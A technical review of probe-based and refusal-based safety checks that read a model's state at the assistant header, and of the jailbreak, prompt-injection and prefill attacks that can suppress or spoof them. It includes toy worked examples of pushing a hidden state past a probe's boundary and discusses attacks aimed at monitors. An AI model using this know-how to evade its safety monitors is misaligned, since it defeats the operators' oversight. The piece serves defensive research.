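# Safety checks that depend on a fixed special token after the user's input: how well they resist jailbreaks

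## How a fixed token can serve as a safety check, and what an attacker can change

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse harmful requests, and many add a separate check that judges a text before the model acts on it. Some of these checks depend on a fixed special token, an unchanging marker that the operator's software places after the text. The check reads its verdict from the model's internal state at that marker or from the words the model produces straight after it. Usually the software would have put the marker there anyway, because it opens the assistant's turn in a chat. The check then needs little extra computation, since the model has already processed the text.

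Model makers usually publish the marker, so an attacker can look it up and write a request designed to get past the check. The attacker could try to make harmful text register as harmless at the marker, or try to forge the marker itself. How well either attempt works depends on how software turns a conversation into tokens and what the model computes at each token.

### The assistant header

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, often short words or parts of longer ones, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Most entries in the vocabulary stand for ordinary text, but model makers reserve a few, called special tokens, to mark structure, such as the start of a turn. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, shows the difference with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Depending on a software setting, the characters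 that spell its assistant marker become either the single reserved number 32001 or six ordinary tokens that look the same on a screen.

A chat is also just a row of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains the conversion: a program supplies a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and a chat template turns the list into one sequence with special tokens in the right places. Templates differ even between close relatives. Two chat models that grew out of the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers. In the format that Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives for its Llama 3 models, a one-line question about France becomes this sequence:

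| Order | Piece of the sequence | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker for the start of the text | Software |
| 2 | Start-of-header marker, the word "user", end-of-header marker, blank line | Software |
| 3 | "What is France's capital?" | User |
| 4 | End-of-turn marker (the assistant header begins here) | Software |
| 5 | Start-of-header marker, the word "assistant", end-of-header marker, blank line (the assistant header ends here) | Software |
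| 6 | The reply | Model |

The assistant header is everything between the user's last word and the reply, including the end-of-turn marker. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this broad sense. Hugging Face warns that without the header, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Meta's *Llama 3.1* page lists an additional role for tool output, so a search result or web page that the model fetches is also in the token sequence, after its own header.

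The token a safety check relies on is called its trigger token. It may be part of the assistant header or a token the designers created for the check.

### Same token, different state

At every layer, a model computes a hidden state for each token, which is a vector (a long list of numbers). A given token starts with the same vector in every prompt, because the model looks it up in a table by the token's number. Each layer then updates the vector. As *False Sense of Security* (2025) explains, an attention step mixes in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and a small network transforms the result. This is called causal attention, and it means that h(t, l), the hidden state of token t at layer l, depends only on h(1, l−1) through h(t, l−1).

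The header comes last in the prompt. Its final token is the same whether the user asks for a cake recipe or a nerve agent, but by the upper layers that token's state can carry information from every word in the user's message. Refusal training encourages the model to encode signs of harm there, because a refusal starts at the very next token, and Zhang and colleagues describe header tokens as aggregators of the evidence before them. An attacker cannot change which token the software puts at the end, but the attacker's words help determine its state, which is all the check uses.

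Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, measured this build-up of evidence in eight open-weight models (models whose weights, the numbers set by training, are public) as they worked through multi-step tasks with tools. Some tool results contained planted instructions. A simple classifier predicted whether the latest tool result was one of these, using only the hidden state just after the assistant marker, before the model had written anything. It reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979, depending on the model, on attacks, tasks and system instructions absent from its training data. AUROC is the chance that a check scores a random bad case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers with random weights averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. In the two models where the team compared positions, the signal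 was strongest near the assistant marker and weaker after the model had written its tool call.

Accuracy also depends on which layer the classifier reads, but later layers are not always better. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports that classifiers for harmful requests improved from 76% accuracy in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. In Dong and colleagues' models, the best layer ranged from the second of 32 to well past the middle.

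### A probe, or a reply

The classifier in both of those studies is a linear probe:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state at the readout position, the token that the check uses. The weights w set how much each number in h counts for or against harm, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b from labelled examples. The sigmoid converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, and the check flags text that scores above a threshold the operator picks.

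A toy model has hidden states of only two numbers, and its probe uses w = (1.5, −1), b = −1 and a threshold of 0.5. After one request, the header's state is (2, 1). The sum is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 1 and the score is 0.73, so the probe flags the request. After a rewritten version of the request, the same header token has the state (1, 1). The sum is now −0.5 and the score is 0.38, so the request passes.

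An attacker could also get past this probe by leaving the first number at 2 and pushing the second above 2. Any sign of harm in the first number would remain, but the second term would outweigh it. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, which gives an attacker many more ways to do this. But the attacker cannot set the numbers directly. They can only choose words, which must move the state across the probe's decision boundary while still conveying the harmful request clearly enough for the model to fulfil it. Whether such words exist for a given model and probe has to be tested by experiment.

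The older way to use the header is to let the model write its reply and see whether it refuses. This takes more computation, and it fails whenever the model does not act on what its hidden states contain. Dong and colleagues found that on difficult tasks, Qwen3.5-27B carried out the planted instructions in 34.6% of attacks, even though a probe could detect those instructions in its hidden states. When a high probe score triggered a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, the figure fell to zero. So a jailbreak that gets a harmful reply has by definition beaten a check based on refusals, but the probe's score may still be high. However, the probe uses one fixed boundary, which an attacker can target.

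The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) score every token as the reply streams out, instead of reading from a single position. They average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token cannot determine the result.

### Jailbreaks, injections and prefills

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get output that the model's developer has tried to prevent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it similarly. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material that the model should treat as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's system to approve it. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user writes the instructions. *The Attacker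 Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which go against the wishes of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which go against those of its user.

David C, who works at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Special tokens are meant to add that distinction, but they are part of the same token sequence as the rest of the input, and the model treats them as boundaries only because it was trained to.

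A prefill is text placed at the start of the assistant's reply, which the model then continues. It has legitimate uses, such as when a programmer writes the first few characters of the output to get a certain format. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) describes prefilling formally. Normally a model draws its first token from P(· | x), the probabilities of each possible next token given the prompt x. With a prefill of k tokens, the first token the model chooses is token k + 1, which it draws from P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ), where the ŷ are the attacker's tokens. If those tokens already sound like agreement, the model is unlikely to continue with a refusal. When the attacker could choose from 23 prefill strategies, the attack succeeded on nearly 100% of harmful requests for almost all the leading open-weight models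 in the paper's comparison, and on 75% for the most resistant model.

A prefill comes after the assistant header, so under causal attention it cannot change the header's state, and a probe there gives the same score with or without the prefill. For the same reason, the probe cannot detect anything harmful that the prefill introduces, which is why Zhang and colleagues insert the header again later in the reply.

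All these routes attack a token-based check through either suppression or spoofing. Suppression means writing input so that the check classifies harmful text as harmless at the genuine trigger token, as in the move from (2, 1) to (1, 1). Spoofing means writing input that the model mistakes for a trigger token, a role marker or a verdict from the operator. Software that keeps reserved tokens out of user text blocks spoofing that uses those tokens, but it doesn't prevent suppression or other kinds of spoofing. Models also infer who is speaking from style, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that they follow style when it conflicts with the role markers.

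### What attackers know and what they can write

An attacker may know:

- the trigger token, which anyone can read off a published chat template
- the model's weights, which allow the attacker to compute the header's hidden state for any text
- the probe, meaning w and b, which turns that hidden state into an exact score

An attacker who knows all three has white-box access. Hiding only the probe may add little protection. Dong and colleagues trained a probe with an AUROC of 0.909 on just 256 examples, so an attacker who has the weights could plausibly train a substitute. An attacker with black-box access, the other extreme, submits text and sees the outcome. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who also receive the model's output probabilities from those who get only the finished text.

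What an attacker can write is a separate matter. It may include:

- the user message, which is open to every customer
- a document that the model retrieves, such as an email or a web page, whose author may have no account with the service
- the start of the reply, where the service permits prefills
- the raw template, special tokens included

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can write all four and can also switch off the check, so a token-based check is useful mainly when an operator runs the model for others. Hosted services can prevent users from writing some of the four. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for developers, documents prefills for some Claude models, but Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Fable 5.1 includes a prefill. Companies that host open-weight models are a middle case, because their customers may be able to write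 only the user message but can first test attacks on their own copy of the weights.

### Counting successes

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks that a human or automatic judge rates as successful. They warn that two such rates are often not comparable, because studies differ in their judges, their harmful requests and how many tries they allow. The number of tries can outweigh the other differences. Struppek and colleagues made 115 attempts per request, and one of their measures counts a request as a success if any attempt works. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt would score about 69% on that measure if the attempts were independent. With no prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer in 115 attempts for 83% of requests.

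The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a check flags. In the toy example, lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the rewritten request, but it would also flag every harmless text that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another. A probe can have a high AUROC and still flag many harmless texts, because AUROC measures ranking and does not depend on which threshold is chosen.

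A static test uses attacks that take no account of the defence, typically from a published collection. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts the attack to defeat the defence. Attacks can succeed far more often in adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found defences that had low attack success rates in static tests but let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

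A probe's measured robustness also depends on what the attack adapts to. Dong and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite planted instructions until the agent obeyed them, and their probes still reached AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on the two models they tried. But the search kept rewrites that fooled the agent, regardless of the probe's score, so we don't know how well the probes would detect attacks optimized to evade them.

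## Any-Depth Alignment: putting the assistant header back during the answer

A probe that reads the assistant header only before the reply starts cannot detect harm that first appears in the answer. Any-Depth Alignment (Zhang et al., October 2025; ICLR 2026) repeats the check while the model is writing. At regular intervals, the operator's software inserts the header again after the text so far and checks the header's hidden states, which now depend on the answer as well as the request.

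### Refusals that wear off

Chat models usually refuse in their first few words or not at all. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) attributes this to refusal training, which mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Attackers can exploit this with a prefill, which is text inserted at the start of the model's reply. When Zhang and colleagues prefilled 25 tokens of a harmful answer, refusal rates on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, fell from about 100% to below 10%, even for recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but a 100-token prefill reduced its refusal rate to below 25%.

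The 2024 paper also describes a remedy, now known as deep alignment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that begin to comply with a harmful request and then break off into a refusal. The break comes at a random point within about the first hundred tokens, so the model practices recovering there but not much further on. Zhang and colleagues expect an arms race in which attackers write longer prefills. They also think deep alignment conflicts with ordinary instruction-following training, which rewards continuing smoothly rather than stopping abruptly.

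*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) applied deep alignment to the same Llama model and found that it sharply reduced the success of prefill attacks but transferred poorly to attacks that insert harmful text elsewhere in the answer. Training against the worst insertions worked better against those attacks and remained competitive against prefills.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) tests a different defence, in which the model commits to a refusal before it answers. The test prefills a harmful answer after that commitment. On Llama, training made the protection fade gradually as the prefill grew, but on Qwen3 it added little. The protection eventually decayed on both models, and the paper's threat model excludes attackers who can write in the assistant's turn. Other training methods have had easier tests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses prefills of 20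 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues use prefills of up to 2,500.

### One check, step by step

Any-Depth Alignment leaves the model's weights alone. A single check works like this:

1. The model writes its answer as usual until it reaches a checkpoint, for example every 25 or every 100 tokens.
2. The software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far. It reuses the key-value cache, the stored results of earlier computation that a model needs in order to process the next token, so the model doesn't have to read the conversation again.
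3. The software adds the assistant header to the end of the copy, and the model processes those few tokens.
4. The software obtains a verdict, either from a short continuation or from a probe.
5. It deletes the copy. If the verdict is "harmful", it stops the answer. Otherwise the model continues from where it was, with no trace of the header in its text.

In the form that Zhang and colleagues call "rethinking", the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header, and the software searches them for a refusal. If it finds one, the user gets the refusal in place of the rest of the answer. This needs no training, and the model often refuses even when it was partway through complying with a request. The header normally marks the start of a reply, which is where the model learned to refuse.

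The other form uses a linear probe to score the hidden state of one header token, without generating the continuation. The software stops the answer if the score is too high.

On a model with 8 billion parameters, each check with the probe took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, regardless of the answer's length. A guard model, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token answer. A probe check takes about as long as writing one token, so checking every 25 tokens makes an answer roughly 4% slower. Rethinking can add 20 tokens per check, which means 20% more writing with a check every 100 tokens and 80% more with a check every 25, although the software could run these checks in parallel with the answer.

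### Training the probe

Zhang and colleagues trained and validated the probe on data from 33,000 conversations, two thirds of them harmless. They cut each answer to 500 tokens and inserted the assistant header every 25 tokens, which gave 20 hidden states per conversation. The 30,000 training conversations therefore produced 600,000 examples, and the other 3,000 produced 60,000 for validation.

The harmless answers come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and WildJailbreak, which includes harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. According to the paper's main text, the harmful answers come from the same two collections, but according to its appendix, a jailbroken GPT model wrote them. This discrepancy matters for some of the results below.

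For each model, the team fixed one header token and one layer:

| Model | Header token that the probe reads | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Part of the marker that closes the user's instruction | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The word "assistant" | 15 |
| Ministral-8B | The marker that closes the user's instruction | 14 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 9B and 27B | The word "model" | 9, 23 and 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The word "assistant" | 19 |
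| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | The fifth token of the header | 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | The marker that opens the message text | 33 |

Neighbouring layers and other header tokens worked about as well as the chosen ones, and on Gemma-2 the accuracy stayed above 96% at all six places the team tried reading the state inside a layer. With the chosen settings, validation accuracy was above 99.5% across model families, compared with 67% for calling everything harmless. Probes on the last token of the answer, with no header inserted, did consistently worse. Inserting just a line break also gave a much weaker signal than inserting any part of the header.

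### Why the signal gets clearer as the answer grows

Zhang and colleagues plotted hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B at several depths, where depth means the number of answer tokens written so far. At depth zero, right after the prompt, the states from harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the answers grew longer, the states of the inserted header separated into two groups, while the states of the last answer token became more mixed.

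The likely reason is that a disguised request can use nearly the same words as an innocent one, and at depth zero the header's state can reflect only those words. Two hundred tokens later, only the answer to the disguised request contains harmful instructions, and attention brings that evidence into the header's state. The last answer token has access to nearly all the same text, but the model uses its state mainly to predict the next word, so much of that state probably concerns grammar and the current sentence.

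The overlap at depth zero may be smaller than it looks. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two for display, and the accuracy printed on each plot comes from a classifier trained on only those two. A probe using the full hidden state could find a boundary that isn't visible in the plots. Dong and colleagues' probes did well at the same position, though they looked for planted instructions rather than harmful requests.

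The team also looked for features in Gemma-2 that become active when the model refuses. During one harmful answer, these features were almost inactive until the inserted header, where they became active, especially on the word "model" and the line break after it. This fits the explanation, but the evidence comes from a single prompt, and the tool for finding features came from Gemma-2's base version, not the chat version under study.

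### Long prefills

Testing a prefill of 500 tokens requires a harmful answer at least that long, which well-behaved models rarely write. Zhang and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a GPT model until it answered every request in four collections of harmful requests. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They used the first d tokens of an answer as a prefill of depth d.

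They compared seven options on Gemma-2-9B. In "self-defence", the model gets a follow-up question asking whether its previous response was harmful. For the undefended model and for deep alignment, they let the model write another 50 tokens and searched for refusal phrases. The table shows how often each option refused or blocked a 500-token prefill. The last column shows how often each refused or flagged prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

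| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | Harmless (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Deep alignment | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Self-defence | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 94.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 8.6% |
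| Header with rethinking | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header with probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

The probe stayed close to 100% on all nine open-weight models, at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. How well rethinking worked depended on how readily the model refuses in general. It did poorly on the DeepSeek model, even though the probe got nearly perfect results from that model's header states.

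Anthropic doesn't give customers access to hidden states, so the team could test only rethinking on Claude Sonnet 4. They imitated the header by adding an extra assistant message after the prefill. Claude's refusal rate had dropped to between 0% and 15% at greater depths, and the extra message brought it back to at least 90%.

The probe's near-perfect score should be discounted because, if the appendix is right, a jailbroken GPT model wrote both the harmful training examples and the test prefills. Zhang and colleagues describe the tests as out of distribution, since the requests come from other collections, but the answers in both sets are probably similar in style, being long, eager and neatly divided into steps. The probe could score well partly by recognizing that style, an advantage the guard models did not have.

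### Jailbreak prompts

Jailbreak prompts are a fairer test because the attacker can write only the user message. The target model has to write the harmful text itself, so the answers no longer come from the model that supplied the training examples.

The team used four well-known attacks. GCG uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, to find a string of characters that makes compliance more likely. AutoDAN produces more readable prompts. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and TAP extends this to a branching search that drops unpromising rewrites. The software checked every 25 tokens, and an attack counted as successful if no check stopped the answer. The table gives average success rates over the four attacks:

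| Model | No defence, AdvBench | Rethinking, AdvBench | Probe, AdvBench | Granite Guardian, AdvBench | Probe, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

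These large reductions make it unlikely that the probe merely recognizes the GPT model's style. The abstract's claim of an average success rate below 3% fits the results on AdvBench, where the five models average 2.5%, but not on JailbreakBench, where they average 5.2%. The AdvBench figures come from only 50 requests, so a single request changes an attack's success rate by 2 percentage points. The probe did worst on Qwen2.5-7B, where GCG got past it in 16% of attempts on AdvBench and 18% on JailbreakBench.

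Granite Guardian let through fewer attacks than the probe for four of the five models on AdvBench and for all five on JailbreakBench. It also flagged far more harmless XSTest prompts, so part of its lead may come from a lower threshold for flagging. Deep alignment helped Llama-2 considerably but hardly helped Gemma-2, where AutoDAN succeeded in 94% of attempts with deep alignment and 92% without it.

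The scoring method overstates the defence's effectiveness by treating an answer as blocked even when the first flag comes after hundreds of harmful tokens. It also understates it by counting an attack that produces harmless nonsense as a success if nothing flags the output.

### When the operator fine-tunes the model

Companies often fine-tune open-weight models, which can erase safety training even when the new data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. After 50 steps, deep alignment's refusal rate under 100-token prefills had fallen from 90% to 10%. The original probe still blocked more than 99% after 1,000 steps. When the fine-tuning data were deliberately harmful, the probe blocked about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2.

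The results for jailbreak prompts are much worse, and the paper gives them little attention. Before fine-tuning, AutoDAN got past the probe on Gemma-2-9B in 2% of attempts. After harmless fine-tuning, the rate was 34% at 100 steps, 42% at 200, 50% at 500 and 44% at 1,000. TAP reached 26%. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning weakened the probe less, with AutoDAN peaking at 20%. Llama-2 was more resistant after harmless fine-tuning, with a highest rate of 18%, for GCG.

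The team had fine-tuned the model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched off, so they tried switching it off while the model processed the inserted header. On Gemma-2, this lowered AutoDAN's success rate at 500 steps from 50% to 38% but raised GCG's from 18% to 36%.

Prefills and AutoDAN probably gave such different results because the harmful text came from different sources. A prefill uses the same GPT-written text before and after fine-tuning. With AutoDAN, the fine-tuned model writes the answer, and its new style may be less like the probe's training examples. Some of the unflagged answers may also have been harmless, since the count doesn't separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Either way, an operator who fine-tunes a model should retrain and retest the probe, even if the new data contain nothing dangerous.

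### Forty checks in one answer

With a check every 25 tokens, a 1,000-token answer goes through 40 checks, and a false alarm at any of them cuts off a harmless answer. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and n = 40, this is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9%. A service that gives a million harmless answers of this length a day would cut off about 39,000 of them. To keep the rate for a whole answer at 0.1%, the false alarm rate for each check could be only about 1 in 40,000. Zhang and colleagues' validation set contains about 40,000 harmless examples, so a rate that low would produce about one error there.

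In practice, errors are correlated because neighbouring checks cover almost the same text. A harmless answer about explosives in mining, for example, may set off several alarms or none. The correlation brings the true figure below 3.9%, towards 0.1% in the extreme case.

Measured over-refusal was low. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe flagged nothing on four of seven standard benchmarks, 0.2% and 0.3% on two others, and 1.8% on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Across nine models, over-refusal stayed near zero for answers of up to 600 tokens, or 24 checks. On XSTest, the probe's flag rate was 0.4%, and the undefended model's own refusal rate was 14.0%. These rates measure different things, and a user would run into both kinds of refusal.

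An operator can reduce false alarms by combining several scores, though this slows detection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages its probe scores on Claude Sonnet 4 over 16 consecutive tokens, and removing the averaging roughly tripled the attack success rate, according to the research newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Averaging 16 header checks that are 25 tokens apart would delay the decision by hundreds of tokens, while requiring two flags in a row would delay it by only 25.

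The same formula probably understates an attacker's chance of passing all 40 checks, because it assumes the checks are independent and an attacker's successes are likely to be correlated. With a 10% chance of passing each check, the formula gives 0.1⁴⁰, which is effectively zero. But the jailbreak prompt stays in the conversation and can influence the header's state at every check. The weights w and the constant b are also the same each time. And if the prompt leads the model to answer in a form unlike anything in the probe's training data, the whole answer will usually have that form.

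Suppose that a share q of attacks defeats the probe at every check, and that it misses the remaining attacks with probability m per check, independently. The share of attacks that get through is then

q + (1 − q)mⁿ

With q = 5% and m = 10%, one check lets through 14.5% of attacks, two let through about 6%, and 40 let through 5%. Adding more checks can never lower the figure below q.

GCG attacks on Qwen2.5-7B had a 16% success rate. If each attack had faced ten independent checks, that rate would imply that the probe missed harmful text at 83% of checks, although its validation error was below 0.5%. More plausibly, the probe missed certain answers from beginning to end, or those answers were short or harmless. Checking more often will therefore stop many attacks earlier, but may help little against an attacker who has found a prompt that evades the probe.

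### Attacks aimed at the probe

GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP all search for prompts that make the model comply. None of them used the probe's score in the search, so they were static tests of the probe, even though GCG had full access to the model's weights. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports an attack aimed at the probe, and the ICLR 2026 abstract lists the same four attacks and no adaptive test. The low success rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the probe or ignore it.

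An attacker who had the model's weights and targeted the probe could get white-box access to it, because the appendix lists the token and layer for each model and the team says it will release its probes. Keeping the probe private might add little protection, because an attacker could train a substitute.

The task would still be harder than getting past a single reading at the end of the prompt. The attacker needs a prompt that makes the model write a harmful answer whose header states look harmless at every checkpoint, and the attacker controls that answer only indirectly. Random variation in the model's wording adds to the difficulty. Prefills remove some of this difficulty because the attacker writes the text directly, but a prefill that hides its meaning from the probe may also fail to steer the model. The published results don't show how much protection this gives, and experience with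 other detectors, covered in a later section, is a reason for caution.

The first check comes at 25 tokens, so it misses shorter answers, and a dangerous answer can be a single name or number. To cover these, an operator would need another check at the end of each answer, which would have to rely on little more than the request.

There is little independent evidence on probes that work during the answer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported good results against prefills, using a probe on the first few tokens of the reply. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the experimental results unsupported.

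### Where the method can run

Zhang and colleagues list several limits of their method. The probe requires access to hidden states, so a company that builds on another company's hosted model can use only rethinking, which let through 60% of jailbreak attacks on Ministral-8B. Like other token-based checks, the probe and rethinking also require the operator to control the software that runs the model.

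Some harmful text may also reach the user before a check stops the answer. With checks every 25 tokens, this could be a line or two even if the probe never misses, and more if it detects the harm late. An operator could avoid this by holding back each block of 25 tokens until its check finishes, but the text would then appear in short bursts.

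## SafeSwitch: a probe on the last token of the prompt, and the requests it misses

Any-Depth Alignment uses evidence that builds up in the answer. A probe at the end of the prompt can act sooner, but it can use only the request. *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses such a probe to help decide whether to switch on a second component that makes the model refuse. When the software applies a chat template, the last token of the prompt is also the last token of the assistant header.

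### Two probes and a refusal head

SafeSwitch multiplies two probabilities:

p(harmful answer) = p(the request is harmful) × p(the model is complying)

The first estimate comes from a probe on the last prompt token. The model then writes three tokens, and a second probe reads the hidden state there to estimate whether the model is complying. If the product of the two estimates is above 0.5, the software replaces only the model's output layer, the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The replacement, called the refusal head, has the same shape, but Han and colleagues trained it on refusals with reasons, written by GPT-4o.

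Each probe is a small neural network that computes 64 weighted sums of the hidden state, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the rest into a classification. A linear probe computes only one weighted sum.

The product of the two probabilities can't exceed either one. If the first probe outputs a 0.17 probability that the request is harmful, the refusal head stays off even if the second probe outputs a probability of 1 that the model is complying. An attacker therefore only needs to lower one probe's score far enough. Two moderate scores can also leave the refusal head off, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

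### Results on familiar requests

Han and colleagues tested SafeSwitch on SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 kinds of unsafe request and includes versions reworded in 20 jailbreak styles, such as role play and appeals to authority. The table also gives scores on XSTest, the set of harmless requests that sound alarming, where a higher score means fewer needless refusals.

| Model | Unsafe requests answered: original | Refusal head always on | SafeSwitch | XSTest score: original | Refusal head always on | SafeSwitch |
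|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 73.5 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 70.5 | 40.5 | 61.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 74.0 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% | 0.8% | 7.6% | 79.0 | 2.0 | 55.5 |

The probes are clearly worth including, because a refusal head that is always on makes the models much less useful. But the safety figures depend on the training data resembling the test requests. The probes were trained on data from SORRY-Bench, and the refusal head on data from SORRY-Bench and another benchmark, TrustLLM. With a refusal head trained on TrustLLM alone, SafeSwitch on Llama answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6%, and on Qwen it answered 52.1%.

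In one of the paper's examples, SafeSwitch missed a request for a cruel remark about someone's parenting that came third in a list, after harmless questions about quantum computers and programming. In another, it wrongly flagged a question about killing a mosquito. Its false-positive rate on XSTest averaged 21.4% across the four models. Han and colleagues suspect that the final token's hidden state may lack useful information from earlier tokens.

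### The same requests inside jailbreak templates

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested the first of the two probes on plain requests and on the same requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. For Llama, Doda used the probe that Han and colleagues released, and for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B, Doda trained new probes in the same way. The plain requests came from a part of SORRY-Bench that the probes had not been trained on. The templates came from HarmBench, another public collection, and gave 900 wrapped prompts.

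| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests detected | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped requests detected | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

On Llama, wrapping a harmful request raised the miss rate from 5% to about 28%. The probes caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other collections, so unfamiliar topics don't explain the increase. A lower threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the probes already flag a quarter to a third of the XSTest prompts.

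The Llama probe's training prompts may not all have been clean, although Doda describes them that way. SORRY-Bench's rewordings include mild jailbreaks, and at least one appears among Han and colleagues' examples of errors. The released probe missed 28% of the wrapped requests, possibly despite having been trained on some mild jailbreaks.

Not all of these probe failures would lead to a harmful answer. Doda did not measure how the models replied, and some would have refused without SafeSwitch. But when the first probe misses a request that the model would comply with, SafeSwitch does not turn on the refusal head.

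### Why a wider probe doesn't help

To test whether 64 weighted sums are too few to capture the signs of harm in a disguised request, Doda trained probes with up to 1,024. Detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%) and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

To find out what the original probes were missing, Doda measured "probe-visible energy". A probe with 64 weighted sums responds only to certain directions of change in the hidden state. Any change at right angles to all 64 sets of weights leaves every sum the same, so it can't affect the score. For a direction d,

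E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

where Πd is the part of d that can change at least one of the sums. Suppose hidden states have three numbers and the probe uses only the first. If jailbreaks differ from harmless prompts by (1, 2, 2), the squared length of the difference is 9, and only 1 of that is in the first number. The probe-visible energy is 1/9, or 11%.

In the real models, the average difference between plain harmful and plain harmless training prompts had an energy of 9.0% to 12.6%. The difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts had an energy of 2.4% to 3.5%. For comparison, Llama's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so a random direction would average 64/4,096, or 1.6%. Llama's 9.0% for plain harmful prompts is about six times that, and its 3.5% for missed jailbreaks is about twice that.

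The comparison is also partly circular. Doda selected the missed jailbreaks for their low scores, so these jailbreaks were bound to differ little from harmless prompts in the directions that raise the score. Much of the remaining difference may come from the template's length and style rather than the harmful request inside it.

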